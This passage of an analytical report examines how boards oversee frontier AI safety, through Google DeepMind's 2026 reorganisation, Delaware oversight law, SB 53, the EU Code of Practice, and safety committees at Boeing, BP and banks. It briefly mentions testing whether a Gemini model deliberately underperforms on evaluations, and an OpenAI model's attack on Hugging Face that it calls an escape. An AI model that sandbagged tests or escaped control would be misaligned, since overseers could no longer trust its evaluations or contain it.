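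Among the board's existing committees, the Audit and Compliance Committee is the natural choice to monitor AI risk. Audit committees are good at checking whether management followed its own rules, such as completing a safety case before a launch. They are less suited to judging whether a test was hard enough. The framework's loose wording would make even the compliance check difficult, because an auditor can hardly establish that the wrong body approved a release if the rules don't specify which body should.

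Alphabet's board could also require a committee's consent for every frontier model. Unlike OpenAI, it would not need a contract between two corporations to do this, because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind.

Whether it ever does so depends heavily on Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders. Both are directors, and their special shares, which carry ten votes each, together give them a majority of the votes. No shareholder proposal can pass if they both oppose it. Their opposition also makes a proposal's support among other shareholders look smaller than it is. If the founders hold 51% of the votes and oppose a proposal, one that wins 20% of the total has the support of about two-fifths of the votes held by everyone else.

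The founders could also vote out directors who blocked an important model. Unlike at Anthropic, the founders' votes can decide every board seat, so a director who opposed management would need the founders to support them or at least not intervene.

Brin may want both speed and safety, but he is unlikely to be a detached judge of whether to delay a model after spending months urging engineers to catch up with competitors. *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026), a Reuters account published by Deccan Chronicle, describes his efforts to fire up Google's staff in the months before the August reorganization, as he had done after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022.

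### New leaders in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since its early days, gave up the title of chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would continue to run Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as its senior vice president and reports to Pichai.

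Pichai said the new role would let Hassabis give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described the change as formalizing a move away from daily management, which fits Hassabis's remark that the Gemini models had been in Kavukcuoglu's hands "for a while".

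Hassabis's title of chair does not appear to give him authority over Kavukcuoglu. The memos do not mention a board for him to chair, and they describe his part in the laboratory's work as advice. If he thought a model was too dangerous to release, he could tell Kavukcuoglu or go to Pichai. His reputation would make him hard to ignore, but either of them could still release the model.

Kavukcuoglu, by contrast, now oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app. The Launch Review forum is also part of Google DeepMind, so one executive leads the unit that builds the models, approves them, and runs one of the main products that depend on them. Hassabis had a similar conflict as chief executive, and the reorganization did not reduce it.

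It also came when Google was under high pressure to release. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that Google had still not released the most powerful version of its latest model, initially planned for June, and that investors feared the company would lose ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reported that Alphabet's shares fell 4% after the announcement. Pichai told staff that Google had to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose".

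Three DeepMind engineers who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2026) thought the laboratory was losing some of its independence as power moved from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called this a "small step" in a longer trend. Their concern is reasonable, but the laboratory's independence from Google is different from its reviewers' independence from management, because DeepMind's former chief executive was also part of management. The laboratory may have lost a leader with enough standing to argue with Pichai about a launch and perhaps win.

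### Moving the reviewers

Later that month the *Wall Street Journal* reported a second change, which bears more directly on safety review. In early September, Google was due to move a team of about 90 people who assess AI's risks and effects on society from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of the report, lists the team's work as including tests for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies of chatbots' psychological effects on people.

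Some members of the team worried that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and so would not know which questions to ask. They also feared that their research would become less independent. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reported concern that the team would become less able to identify risks in new models.

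Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products. This argument has some merit, since scattered teams can duplicate work or miss problems that no single team is responsible for, and a larger group may have more influence.

Another argument for the move, which Google did not make in that statement, is that the reviewers no longer work for Kavukcuoglu, the executive who builds the models. Formally, they are more independent than they were in August, because he cannot cut their budget or decide their promotions.

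In practice the reviewers probably lost more than they gained. Their new division answers to Pichai, as their old one did, so they are no more independent of the chief executive than before. Their new colleagues also have reasons to dislike bad news. A finding that Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon would be awkward for a division that may be negotiating with governments over how to regulate such models. The reviewers also now depend on another part of the company for access to unfinished models, which they need to raise problems before a launch date is fixed.

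In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google's Responsible AI teams would move from its research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It isn't clear how many of the same people moved both times. Still, if that closeness improved safety work, Google should explain why greater distance in 2026 would not harm it.

Google could have answered much of the criticism by guaranteeing in writing that the team would have access to every frontier model during training and could present its findings to Alphabet's directors without an executive editing them first. With both guarantees, the team might have been better off outside Google DeepMind. It is also unclear what became of the Responsibility and Safety Council, whose co-chair, King, led responsibility work at the laboratory in 2025.

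### Releases that reviewers stopped, and one they did not

None of the four bodies is publicly known to have stopped a release, but an older Google review team, known as RESIN, did. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, it stopped the release of AI image generators and of voice synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes. Most product teams did not have to consult RESIN, so it could generally stop a product only when the team came to it for advice. Google's privacy reviewers, by contrast, had to see every project.

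In 2022 Google moved RESIN into the compliance unit of global affairs, the division that received the responsibility team four years later. The company's reason was "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". Some members worried about how the move would affect their work, and similar worries arose in 2026.

Google released its chatbot Bard in 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. Employees who tested it called it "worse than useless" and a "pathological liar", and some wanted to hold it back. Gizmodo, relaying a Bloomberg report based on accounts from current and former staff, wrote that Google's leadership, including AI ethics lead Jen Gennai, overruled them. If this second-hand account is right, the head of ethics review sided with management against members of the team, which is a risk in any internal council led by an executive.

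The two cases suggest that Google's reviewers could stop products the company didn't need, but could not stop one it felt it had to release to answer a competitor. Two episodes are limited evidence, and both happened before the current bodies took shape. But a frontier Gemini model is much more like Bard than like an experimental voice generator, so reviewers may find it similarly hard to stop.

Google has since shown that it can hold back an important model. On 30 September 2026 it released Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, only to a limited group for the time being (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program, on independent outside testing, and on whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms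 on them.

The restriction on Argon is the best available evidence that Google's process can restrain a launch, and it came eight weeks after the leadership change that critics feared would favor speed. It is weaker evidence that the councils can restrain one, because the Launch Review forum may have insisted on the restriction, or Kavukcuoglu and Pichai may have chosen it themselves, perhaps because of what OpenAI had just been through with Hugging Face. The earlier delay, from June, is weaker evidence still, since Fortune's reporting on stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout suggests ordinary engineering trouble.

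## What the law asks of boards, and how safety committees have worked in other industries

Delaware law requires the directors of every corporation formed there to oversee its most serious risks. This duty covers the directors of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, even though Alphabet has no board committee that approves Gemini models. California and the European Union have added rules for AI developers. Boeing, BP and large banks have had board committees on safety or risk for years, and their experience provides some evidence of what such committees achieve.

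### The duty of oversight

Delaware lawyers call claims under this duty "Caremark claims", after a health care company whose employees had paid doctors to refer patients. In 1996 the Court of Chancery approved a settlement of the shareholders' case and wrote that directors must judge in good faith whether the company's reporting system will bring them the information they need in time. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court said directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

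A shareholder who sues directors for failing to oversee management must show bad faith. Courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but according to Open Casebook's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)*, this deference covers only actions, not omissions. The standard of liability for omissions is also lenient, though. A director who supervised management carelessly is liable only if the failure was bad enough to count as disloyalty. The Caremark opinion called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law for a plaintiff to win on.

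Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people it harmed. Before they can sue, they usually have to show that at least half the board could not decide impartially whether the company should bring the case itself. At OpenAI, shareholders could sue the Group's directors this way. The Foundation has no shareholders, so the attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing its directors' duties.

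### Contaminated ice cream

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, sold ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria. Eight adults fell ill and three died. According to a shareholder's complaint, management had seen growing evidence of listeria for two years without telling the board. The only remark about sanitation in the minutes for 2014 is that an outside audit "went well". Texas health officials had told the company about positive tests before the directors met on 19 February 2015, but nobody raised the subject at the meeting. The first recall began four days later.

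The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2018. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside audits and regular reports from senior managers, so the court thought the shareholder's real complaint was that the controls had worked badly.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of a shareholder's suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Manuals and audits showed that management was following some standard rules, but not that the board was monitoring food safety. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring management to report on it. Because Blue Bell sold almost nothing but ice cream, the court called food safety "mission critical" and held that directors must at least try to set up a reasonable system for monitoring it. The ruling let the case continue without deciding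 whether the directors were liable.

The court also took a broader view of independence than the stock exchanges do. One director, W.J. Rankin, had spent 28 years at Blue Bell, rising from assistant to chief financial officer under the family that ran it. The family had led a charitable effort that got a college building named after him. The lower court thought Rankin was independent because he had once voted against the chief executive, Paul Kruse, on whether Kruse should also chair the board. The Supreme Court said that suing someone is a much bigger step than opposing him in a vote on governance, and that long friendships and debts of gratitude matter when judging independence.

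That reasoning applies less strongly to an AI safety committee. An earlier Delaware opinion, which the Supreme Court quoted, observed that refusing a colleague's request is easier than deciding that the colleague should face a lawsuit. A director who is too close to the chief executive to sue him may therefore still be able to refuse to approve a model.

According to the complaint, the directors voted to separate Kruse's two jobs, but after Kruse threatened to resign, they reversed the decision in a second vote, with only Rankin and one other director opposed. As at OpenAI in 2023, the board had the authority to act against its chief executive but could not sustain its decision.

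### Boeing's directors in court

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders pursue claims that the directors had failed to oversee aircraft safety.

Boeing's board had an audit committee that dealt with risk, but no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety. The board did not discuss safety regularly, and management decided when to report on it. The shareholders also had a case under the second part of the *Stone* test, because the first crash was an obvious warning and, on the facts they alleged, the directors did not properly investigate it. Boeing's aircraft needed approval from federal regulators, but that did not excuse the board from having its own system for monitoring safety.

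In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) placed the ruling in a series of product-safety cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability. The claim later settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid it, so the directors' own money was at much less risk than the phrase "personal liability" suggests.

### Why a committee can satisfy a court

To meet the duty, the directors of a frontier AI company should give a committee or the full board clear responsibility for safety, discuss it on a regular schedule, require management to report on it, and act on serious warnings. Creating a safety committee accomplishes much of this. The court in *Marchand* noted that shareholders usually lose when they have to concede that a relevant committee, a regular reporting procedure or outside monitors existed.

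Courts ask whether directors made an honest effort and don't judge afterwards how well the oversight system worked. People had died or been injured in General Motors cars, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against the directors because the board did receive reports on risk. The shareholders' real complaint was that the system should have been better. In another case, management had deliberately hidden wrongdoing from the audit committee, and the court again dismissed the claim. A committee that receives a misleading briefing may therefore protect its members from liability without protecting the public.

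The attack on Hugging Face shows how the law could apply to OpenAI. A shareholder would struggle to argue that the company had no board-level system, because three of the Group's directors sit on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. To win on the second theory, the shareholder would have to show that directors knew of the warnings in June and early July and consciously ignored them. No public account suggests that the warnings reached the directors, and not having heard them leaves the directors in a better legal position. They have less protection now, because they know about the July attack and would find it hard to explain ignoring another escape.

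Anthropic's directors would also have a good defense, because they have a safety and risk committee, receive Risk Reports and hear about employees' complaints every quarter. Alphabet's position is harder to judge, because a shareholder would first have to persuade a court that Gemini's safety is mission critical to a company that also runs Google's search and advertising businesses. The AGI Futures Council would help Alphabet's directors show that they discuss AI risk, although its known subjects are mostly long-term.

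The duty also encourages paperwork. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), a summary of the law firm's advice, stressed that directors should document their oversight in a form the company can produce when shareholders demand its records. The firm thought this documentation was perhaps even more important for litigation than the oversight itself. The advice is legally sensible, and good minutes could help an attorney general find out why a committee approved a model, but a board can also produce excellent minutes while asking few hard questions.

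None of this gives a committee a veto. Directors can meet the duty by receiving regular reports, asking about them and leaving the release decision to the chief executive.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the developers the law targets.

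The law requires each of these companies to publish and follow a safety framework. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the framework must describe how the company approaches "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of its safety processes. It must also describe how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not specify who must do this review, so a company could comply by writing that its chief executive decides alone.

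SB 53 requires companies to give staff who work on serious safety risks a way to report dangers anonymously. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a report accusing an officer or director of wrongdoing does not go to that person. This could help a committee that otherwise relies on management's briefings. At OpenAI, though, the directors entitled to the reports are presumably those of the Group, the business that trains the models. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are observers there, not directors, so their access may depend on what the company chooses to share with them.

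The law also requires large developers to give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They do not have to give the summary to their own boards.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and a far smaller share for the companies discussed here. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million while considering the bill.

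The most useful part of SB 53 for a safety committee is the requirement that a company follow its own framework. If OpenAI's framework said that no frontier model may be released without the committee's approval, releasing one without it would break state law as well as a private contract. OpenAI could later delete that rule, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore enforce a committee's veto if a company chose to create one, but it doesn't require any company to do so.

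### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. According to the European Commission (2025), developers can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is much more specific about boards than SB 53. It asks companies to assign responsibility for risk at several levels, and presumes that a company has done this properly if it makes four kinds of appointment:

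- A board committee, or one or more "suitable independent bodies", oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
- The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, who does not run research or products, supports and monitors risk management.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the system is adequate.

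The audit role could help a great deal, because a committee with its own line to internal auditors can check management's account. Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework guarantees this. The Code also requires boards to oversee whether the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. This would be an improvement for OpenAI's committee, which has no known staff. But OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives European oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary, so the company could try to meet the requirement there without giving the committee any of these resources.

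The rule about executives slightly supports Google's decision to move its AI responsibility team to global affairs, a division that does not build models. But under the Code, the people who monitor risk should also have suitable access to information.

The Code is weaker on independence. It carefully defines the term for outside evaluators, who may not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, but not for the bodies that oversee risk. Because it gives "councils" as an example of such bodies, Google could argue that one of its internal councils qualifies, although a council of executives is hardly independent of management.

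Companies must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market, and must add safeguards and reassess if they find the risk unacceptable. But the Code does not require the board committee to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It defines a "confirmed" framework or model report as one that has all the approvals the company's own governance procedures require, so the company decides who must approve these documents.

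| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary, but supports compliance with the binding AI Act |
| Board's part | Directors receive staff reports of danger every quarter | A board committee or another independent body oversees risk |
| Who approves a release | The company chooses | The company chooses |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

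European officials hold the strongest power over a release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the enforcement actions the European Commission can take from August 2026. But the Commission can recall a model only after its release, and would first need to learn that something was wrong.

### Boeing's committee and the door plug

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second 737 MAX crash. The committee was responsible for overseeing safety in the design, manufacture and operation of Boeing's aircraft, and its first chair was a retired admiral. The board's earlier lack of such a committee later counted against the directors in court.

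On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills the space for an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. No record showed that anyone had removed the bolts. The investigators mainly blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers.

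The Federal Aviation Administration had convened an expert panel before the accident. In February 2024, the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture. That finding is troubling for a board committee that gets much of its information from senior management.

The committee had then existed for more than four years, so it had not been enough to fix Boeing's manufacturing. It may still have prevented other failures, and no one can observe how Boeing would have done without it. Directors cannot inspect bolts themselves, but they can ask whether the factory records every part that workers remove and whether mechanics feel able to stop the line. They need someone other than the factory's managers to check the answers. The on-call decision at OpenAI to let a test continue before the Hugging Face attack was about as far from a board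 committee's direct oversight as a missing bolt in a factory.

### BP before and after Deepwater Horizon

BP already had a safety committee when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, which makes it a harder case for supporters of such committees. A panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had not provided effective leadership on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks at industrial sites. The panel called for stronger board oversight and an independent monitor.

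BP's board had a Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee made up of non-executive directors. After the Baker report, BP also appointed an outside expert, Duane Wilson, to report to the board on the progress of its US refineries without having to rely on executives' summaries. This was a serious arrangement by the standards of today's AI companies.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting a huge oil spill. The US government's commission on the spill blamed management failures at BP and its contractors, including poor communication and poor handling of late changes to the well's design. Wilson's assignment covered refineries, where the previous disaster had happened, but not offshore drilling.

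In response, BP's board formed a separate committee to oversee the work in the Gulf, and later appointed another outside expert to check whether BP was carrying out the recommendations of its internal investigation. The board committee continued to monitor, but the power to intervene in operations went to a new safety division, which reported to the chief executive and placed its own staff inside the operating businesses.

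In the following years BP reported far fewer serious leaks. The reforms probably helped, but BP also sold tens of billions of dollars of assets, faced closer attention from regulators and had just been through a disaster that threatened its survival. Nobody can separate the committee's contribution from these other factors. The case is better evidence of how a committee can fail, by watching the site of the last accident while another part of the company takes the next big risk. An AI company's committee that concentrates on public releases could similarly overlook risks from training and internal use.

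### Evidence from banks

Single disasters are a poor guide to how committees usually perform, because nobody investigates the accidents that committees prevent. Banks allow a better comparison, since many publish similar information about their boards and losses.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied large listed US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of the strength and independence of each bank's risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive and whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee met often and included experienced directors. Their main measure of risk was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst trading days of the year.

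Banks that scored higher on the index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. But a cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case its caution explains the lower risk more than the officer does. Comparing the same bank at different times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a bank's attitude to risk can change. The index also combines the risk officer with the committee, so its results don't show how much a committee achieves alone.

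Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that in the crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ordinary measures of governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results. This too is a correlation, and share returns are not a measure of safety. Still, it suggests that a board gains more from a direct source of information than from a few more directors who pass a formal test of independence.

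The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows a somewhat better test of cause and effect, because it required many US banks to have a board risk committee whether or not they wanted one. Stulz and colleagues (2021) found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that establishing such a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argued that a committee may still be valuable, because its job is to help the bank take the right amount of risk for its shareholders, which is not always less risk.

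That argument is reasonable for banks but not very reassuring for AI. The right amount of risk for shareholders can be far too much for everyone else, particularly if a catastrophe would cost the public much more than the company could pay. OpenAI's mission-only rule is meant to address this by requiring directors to disregard shareholders' profit in safety decisions. The committees in the bank studies had no comparable rule, so the studies may understate what OpenAI's committee could do.

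Bank regulators also expect more of boards than AI rules require. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, says that firms such as banks and insurers in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, should have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. Bank supervisors can examine how these arrangements work in practice, whereas SB 53 relies mostly on what AI companies publish about themselves.

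### What carries over to AI companies

OpenAI's safety committee has almost the same information problem as committees in other industries, because it also depends heavily on management's reports. The evidence from banks, though only suggestive, supports giving the committee a senior risk officer or auditors who report to it directly.

Managers on an oil rig make too many small decisions for a board committee to approve them all. AI companies have a clearer point at which to stop, because releasing a model is a single decision, and one that may affect millions of people. A committee with an approval right can block a release. The committees at Boeing and BP were not set up to use that kind of power, so their failures are weak evidence against a veto over releases. Those failures are more worrying for training and internal testing, when staff make decisions every day.

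An AI safety committee's job is harder because AI companies develop products so quickly. Boeing takes years to develop an aircraft, while OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to a planned successor within weeks. Directors in aviation and banking can also judge what they hear against long records of accidents and losses, while an AI committee has much less to compare a test result with. A court applying the duty of oversight would very rarely penalize committee members for approving a model that turned out to be dangerous.
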